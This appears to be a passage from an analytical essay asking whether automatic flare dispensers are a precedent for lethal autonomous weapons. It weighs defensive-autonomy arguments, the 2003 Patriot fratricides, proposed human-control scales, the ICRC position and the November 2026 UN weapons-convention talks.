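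No treaty yet turns such a definition into a rule. States negotiating at the United Nations agreed on basic elements of a treaty in September 2026, and a review conference on 16 to 20 November will consider the next steps. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian delegates removed from the draft a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike, along with the words "predictably" and "reliably". It is unclear whether the requirement would have covered a missile in flight. If it had, a person would have had time to verify a missile half a minute away, but not one fired from 1 km.

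## Judging what this shows about lethal autonomy

States have argued for more than a decade about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, while automatic flares draw little public objection. One could treat flares as a precedent for autonomy, an exception that needs conditions, or a warning, or as irrelevant to the debate.

Most of the published argument is about other systems, such as ships and ground batteries that shoot down missiles and aircraft, or tanks that destroy incoming rockets. Applying it to flares is an inference, and some parts of the argument carry over better than others.

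### Machines already defend crews by themselves

Arguments for accepting autonomy often start from what armed forces already do. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for an American think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that used or were developing defensive weapons able to select and attack incoming threats under human supervision. They explain that the attacks arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot and still defend effectively.

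Scharre and Horowitz's list has three kinds of system: air and missile defences such as Aegis on ships and Patriot on land, guns that protect bases against rockets and shells, and active protection for vehicles. Flares and laser jammers are not on it. They mention countermeasures only as tricks that missile seekers can now recognise, and they cite the Auto-GCAS ground-collision system as an example of useful automation.

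The argument from time fits flares at least as well as it fits Aegis. But Scharre and Horowitz also argue that a machine is autonomous only with respect to a particular task. A toaster and a land mine both work on their own once set, but they carry very different risks because they do different things. By the same reasoning, a machine that releases decoys by itself is weak evidence about a machine that chooses whom to shoot.

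They describe current use as narrow. The systems defend places and vehicles with people in them, attack objects rather than people, and have supervisors who can intervene. They concede that a supervisor may be too late to prevent a mistaken engagement and able only to stop the next one. Likewise, a Chinook crew may be too late to prevent a mistaken automatic flare release and able only to stop the next one.

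American officials have made a broader argument that does not depend on speed. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel. Ney saw no intrinsic value in operating a weapon by hand. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Human control can help with all three, he said, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

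Jensen, an American law professor, agrees that the law prescribes an analysis but does not require a person to carry it out. His examples of existing systems include the Phalanx gun and the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it finds an enemy radar. He also borrows a scenario from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance and the staff who checked the target, so many people besides the pilot share control of the strike. Control of an automatic flare release is shared in much the same way, since engineers, mission data specialists and commanders have settled nearly everything before take-off.

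The argument that humans have too little time to approve each action is much weaker for weapons that stay in the air for hours. Jensen cites a flight time of up to nine hours for the newest Harpy. On the round figures used earlier, a crew has 1.5 seconds to approve flares against a missile fired from 2 km, but an operator with a munition circling for hours can usually look at the target and decide. Jamming might cut the radio link, but that is as much a reason to bring the weapon home as to let it choose its own target.

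Ney's argument survives this objection, because he asks only whether the weapon complies with the law. The difficulty is finding evidence that it does. A missile warner's success at detecting a hot motor coming towards the aircraft does not show that software can recognise a surrendering soldier. Jensen accepts that machines currently lack humanlike judgement and that no state may field a weapon unable to apply the rules. He concludes only that the law leaves room for lethal autonomous weapons, not that anyone has built an acceptable one.

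### An exception with conditions

Some people who want a ban on autonomous weapons would still let machines defend crews. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose a treaty requiring a human to select the target and decide to engage it every time a robotic weapon uses force. They would exempt strictly defensive systems, such as those that intercept missiles and artillery, where human safety is at stake and people react too slowly. They do not discuss decoys.

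The exemption applies only to a system that defends a vehicle or place with people in it, has an accountable supervisor, and never attacks people by itself. The supervisor needs adequate information and as much time as possible to abort a mistake. Gubrud and Altmann also require strict necessity, so where a person could react, the system should wait for a human decision until waiting longer would be unsafe.

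Under this test, the suite would alert the crew, hold the flares for as long as the missile's flight time allowed, and release them unless the crew refused. Using the earlier round figures, it could wait 3.5 seconds for a missile fired from 3 km away but could not wait at all for one fired from 1 km. None of the AN/ALE-47's modes works this way, because semi-automatic mode releases nothing until a crew member presses a switch and automatic mode leaves no time to refuse.

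A "release unless refused" rule would reduce protection, because late flares may work less well and an optical warner can only estimate how long release can be delayed. The delay would give the crew a second or two to reject a false alarm, which it probably could not identify anyway. The rule suits interceptors much better, especially against a long-range missile that takes half a minute to arrive.

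Gubrud and Altmann's condition that people be aboard would exclude an uncrewed aircraft such as the CA-1 Europa if it carried interceptors. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles from senior review, so the two approaches, which agree about the crewed Black Hawk, would differ if an uncrewed aircraft replaced it.

They also worry about verification. A weapon that needs a person's approval may need only new software to act without it, and inspectors cannot prove that no hidden automatic mode exists. The control panel may change little, as with the Chinook's SEMI setting, which released flares without consent under one software load. They propose a tamper-proof recorder, which they call a "glass box". The armed forces keep the full record of each engagement, and the recorder stores a time stamp and a digital fingerprint of it. If an inquiry later asks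 for the record, comparing it with the fingerprint reveals any alteration.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for the same group, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey to grade control by the kind of weapon and where it operates. Their examples of acceptable defensive systems are Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, all of which shoot at incoming weapons. The last column below extends their scale to a flare dispenser.

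| Level | Division of work | Nearest equivalent on a flare dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Manual mode, when a crew member sees the missile |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | None |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Semi-automatic, as its manufacturer describes it |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Automatic, for releases after the first |
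| 5 | A program acts with no further human involvement | Automatic, for the first flares after a declaration |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the rule and allow the others only through agreed exceptions. They accept level 4 for defending vehicles and sites with people in them, and reject level 5 altogether. In the last seconds before impact, levels 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart. A system that gives its supervisor half a second to abort is nominally at level 4 but effectively at level 5. If a dispenser in automatic mode were a weapon, it would fail their test on the first release, and Phalanx might also fail against a fast enough missile.

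They also regard software that learns from data as a strong reason for more human control, because its behaviour is harder to predict. The U.S. Army's newer missile warning systems use machine learning to cue lasers and flares. If the same software cued interceptors, this principle would call for human approval, but a missile fired from 1 km away would leave no time for it. A designer would have to give up one of three things: the learned classifier, the automatic launch or the protection at short range.

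The main weakness of any exemption for defence is that almost anyone can claim it. Mines defend positions too, and armies have laid them where they killed civilians for years afterwards. Preventing abuse therefore depends mostly on the conditions attached to the exemption. Of these, supervision is the one that short flight times undermine, and all these writers rely on it.

### A warning from air defence

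*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, rejects the assumption that existing defensive systems are harmless precedents. Its argument draws only on air defence, examining the automated features of 28 systems and then four cases in which such systems shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

In their account, operators have moved from controlling these weapons to watching them. The machines work too fast and do too many complex things for a person to weigh a particular shot, and each new automatic feature reduces the person's role a little more. Armed forces then come to regard the reduced role as normal, so daily practice sets the standard without any government having to announce it.

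Evidence of what can go wrong in automatic mode comes from the Patriot, an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States ran it in automatic mode to counter ballistic missiles. Once an operator had set a battery to "ready", it could fire without further human action, and the crew had only a few seconds to veto a launch.

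In late March 2003 a Patriot battery classed a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself, received no answer and fired. Bode and Watts date the loss to 24 March, although the British accident file they cite gives 22 March. On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

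Between those losses, another battery locked its radar on to an American F-16. The pilot, alerted that a radar was targeting him, attacked and destroyed the battery. A warning can therefore lead a pilot to fire on his own side even when the suite itself releases nothing.

The two shootdowns were 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a share the U.S. Army called unacceptable. With so few engagements, the result is statistically compatible with a long-run share anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent, and even 2 per cent would be alarming for a weapon that destroys aircraft.

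It is less clear how far automation caused the losses. The British accident summary, as quoted by Bode and Watts, states that the missile crew fired once the track had met all the classification criteria. The operators may therefore have approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. If so, they consented without exercising judgement, much like a helicopter pilot who presses a button whenever the missile alert sounds.

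After the losses, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had long worked on the system, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to request it. The Army also stopped using CMWS for a time because of its false alarms. Both cases show that armed forces can take back authority from a machine, at least after obvious failures. Bode and Watts reply that such changes adjusted procedures but did not reopen the question of whether to keep automating.

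Their other three cases point less clearly at automatic firing:

- In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Its crew had about four minutes, misread the data from Aegis and believed that the airliner was descending towards them. The captain of a nearby frigate, which had the same radar data but no Aegis, held fire.
- In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Nobody has established publicly which mode its operators used.
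- In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar picture. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because its software would not have classed an airliner as a cruise missile.

Bode and Watts also chose these cases because they ended badly, so the cases cannot show how often air defences make such mistakes. The cases are good evidence that people judge poorly when a machine gives them a conclusion and they have a few seconds to act on it. This weakens the argument for automatic firing less than it weakens the argument for the usual remedy, which is to have a person approve each shot.

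With flares, the warning is more about crews' habits than about the consequences. A crew that has stopped heeding its alerts may end up with an empty dispenser or a field on fire. If the same crew then flew with interceptors and a similar switch that let them launch automatically, it would bring the same habits to a weapon that can destroy another aircraft.

Bode and Watts propose that operators must understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it tends to fail, know the situation around them, and be able to question the machine. A Chinook crew could meet the first two requirements by reading the notes in the manual and keeping track of friendly aircraft. It could meet the third only before a missile appeared, by deciding whether to trust the missile warner on that flight.

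### Flares are not weapons

The remaining view is that flares are irrelevant to lethal autonomy because they attack nothing. None of the writers above defends it directly, but it follows from the usual definitions. The March 2026 version of the ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* keeps the definition described earlier, under which an autonomous weapon applies force to its targets. A flare applies no force to the missile and instead misleads its seeker.

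On this view, a dispenser belongs with the car air bags that Scharre and Horowitz list among everyday automatic functions. Like a dispenser, an air bag fires by itself because the people it protects cannot react in time, and it can hurt someone when it fires needlessly. Hardly anyone considers air bags a step towards machines that kill on purpose.

The view is largely right about ethics. The strongest objections to lethal autonomy concern machines that decide whether a person lives, and automatic flare release involves no such decision. The view is also right about accuracy. In the earlier example, flares were worth releasing even when only 1 alarm in 2,001 was real. A warner can be wrong nearly every time and still be a good flare trigger, so the fact that crews accept it doesn't show that it identifies targets reliably.

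Some of the record on automatic countermeasures is relevant to lethal autonomy. The evidence about how quickly people react, whether they heed repeated alerts and what a mode label means in practice concerns the crew and the software, so it would still apply if the cartridge held an interceptor. BAE Systems designed Smart D2 to hold flares and interceptors in one dispenser, so an air force could change the consequences of an alarm by changing what it loads.

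Jamming lasers are harder to classify because they direct energy at the missile's seeker. The Red Cross paper names close-in guns and active protection for vehicles as existing autonomous weapons. It mentions deceptive countermeasures only once, as something an enemy may use to disrupt such a weapon. An aircraft dropping flares does the same to a heat-seeking missile.

### Which conditions carry over

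People who defend existing systems rely on several conditions. The table applies five of them to flares, the interceptors described earlier, ground- or ship-based air-defence missiles, and weapons that select people.

| Condition | Flares | Interceptors | Air-defence missiles | Weapons that select people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is an object | Yes, and the flare does not strike it | Yes, but a false alarm could send one towards an aircraft | Only against missiles and drones; other aircraft have people aboard | No |
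| Harm from a mistake is bounded | Mostly; a flare burns for seconds, but a fire can spread | Less so; the munition can fly for kilometres | No; one mistake can destroy an airliner | No; software can repeat the mistake |
| The people it protects bear the risk | Partly; people under the flight path share it | Partly; so do other aircraft and people below | Rarely; the operators are not in the aircraft they misidentify | Rarely; the operator may be far away |
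| A person sets the mode | Yes | Yes, over a radio link if the aircraft has no crew | Yes | Yes, if only by launching it |
| The situation is narrowly defined | Yes; a light behaves like an approaching missile | Yes over empty sea, less so near other traffic | Fairly, for ballistic missiles; much less for aircraft | Rarely; a person's status can change in a moment |

A person sets the mode in every column, just as a person arms every land mine, so this condition does not separate a flare dispenser from a weapon that searches for people. The important difference is how much that person can foresee when setting the mode. A pilot who selects automatic flares knows roughly what each release will do, but someone who launches a weapon that searches for people does not know whom it will find.

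Requiring the target to be an object also needs care. The Patriot battery classed its target as a missile, which is an object, but the target was an aircraft with two men inside. A reviewer should therefore ask what could match the target description by mistake. This hardly matters for flares, because they do no harm to a rooftop or a wingman's rocket mistaken for a threat.

A defensive weapon can also differ from automatic countermeasures by attacking people. Scharre and Horowitz mention a South Korean sentry robot that targets people, and note that sources disagree on whether it can fire without a person's authorisation. Such a gun could defend an occupied post in a small zone that civilians cannot enter, under constant supervision. It would meet several of the conditions but still attack people, which Gubrud and Altmann would forbid in every case.

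The earlier decision rule shows how much the outer columns differ. Suppose one person in a crowd of 1,000 is a lawful target, and a classifier recognises 99 per cent of lawful targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 11 people, about one of them a lawful target, so the chance that a flagged person is a lawful target is about 9 per cent.

If losing the aircraft is 10,000 times as bad as releasing flares needlessly, the system should release them whenever the probability of a real missile exceeds about 0.01 per cent. The threshold for shooting a person is much higher. If killing a bystander is as bad as letting a target go, the probability that the person is a target must exceed 50 per cent, and if it is ten times as bad, 91 per cent. A classifier that is excellent for releasing flares could therefore be indefensible for shooting people.

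Even this comparison makes the weapon look better than it should. The Red Cross argues that deciding who is a combatant takes a judgement about values and context that no formula can fully capture. A person may be wounded, or surrendering, or a civilian who has stopped taking part in the fighting. The missile warner doesn't require that judgement, because an approaching missile cannot surrender.

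Interceptors resemble flares in most respects when used over open sea with no other traffic, but they resemble air-defence missiles when used on the approach to a busy airport. An air force that cites flares as a precedent for firing interceptors automatically therefore has a reasonable case on some parts of a flight and a poor one on others.

### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The ICRC set out a position on autonomous weapons in May 2021 and published the original version of this paper in October 2025. The paper describes current practice much as Scharre and Horowitz do: armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under supervision. It argues that these limits are loosening as AI enters targeting and developers pursue a wider range of targets, and it calls for a treaty to make them legally binding.

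The treaty would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would limit all other autonomous weapons in the types of target they attack, how long they operate, how large an area they cover and how much they can do. They could be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only under human supervision with the means to intervene and switch them off in time.

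The Red Cross treats each automatic attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can judge whether the attack is lawful. A pilot who set an interceptor suite to automatic would therefore have to consider every launch it might make until someone switched it off. A gun on a fixed base covers a small, familiar area, but a tanker flying at 250 metres per second travels 900 km in an hour, possibly over several towns and under several airways. Crews could meet the requirement more easily by enabling interceptors only on stretches of the route that planners had checked.

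The proposed treaty would be stricter than the Pentagon's exemption for defending crewed platforms, which has no general rule against use near civilians. It would still allow automatic interceptors in some places, and it would probably not cover flares and chaff.

States discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. The government experts submitted elements for an instrument to the November 2026 review conference in Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners went into the meeting seeking a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate on states that used the convention's consensus rule to block progress.

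Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference agreed on less, giving the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish negotiating a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

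Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October. That count is not directly comparable with the campaign's 98, because fewer states belong to the convention than to the General Assembly.

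The expert group should finish in late 2028. The U.S. Air Force's five-year spending plan for defending large aircraft runs beyond that date, so the group could still settle how a treaty treats aircraft interceptors before they enter routine service. It would have to discuss these interceptors, which hardly feature in the published debate.
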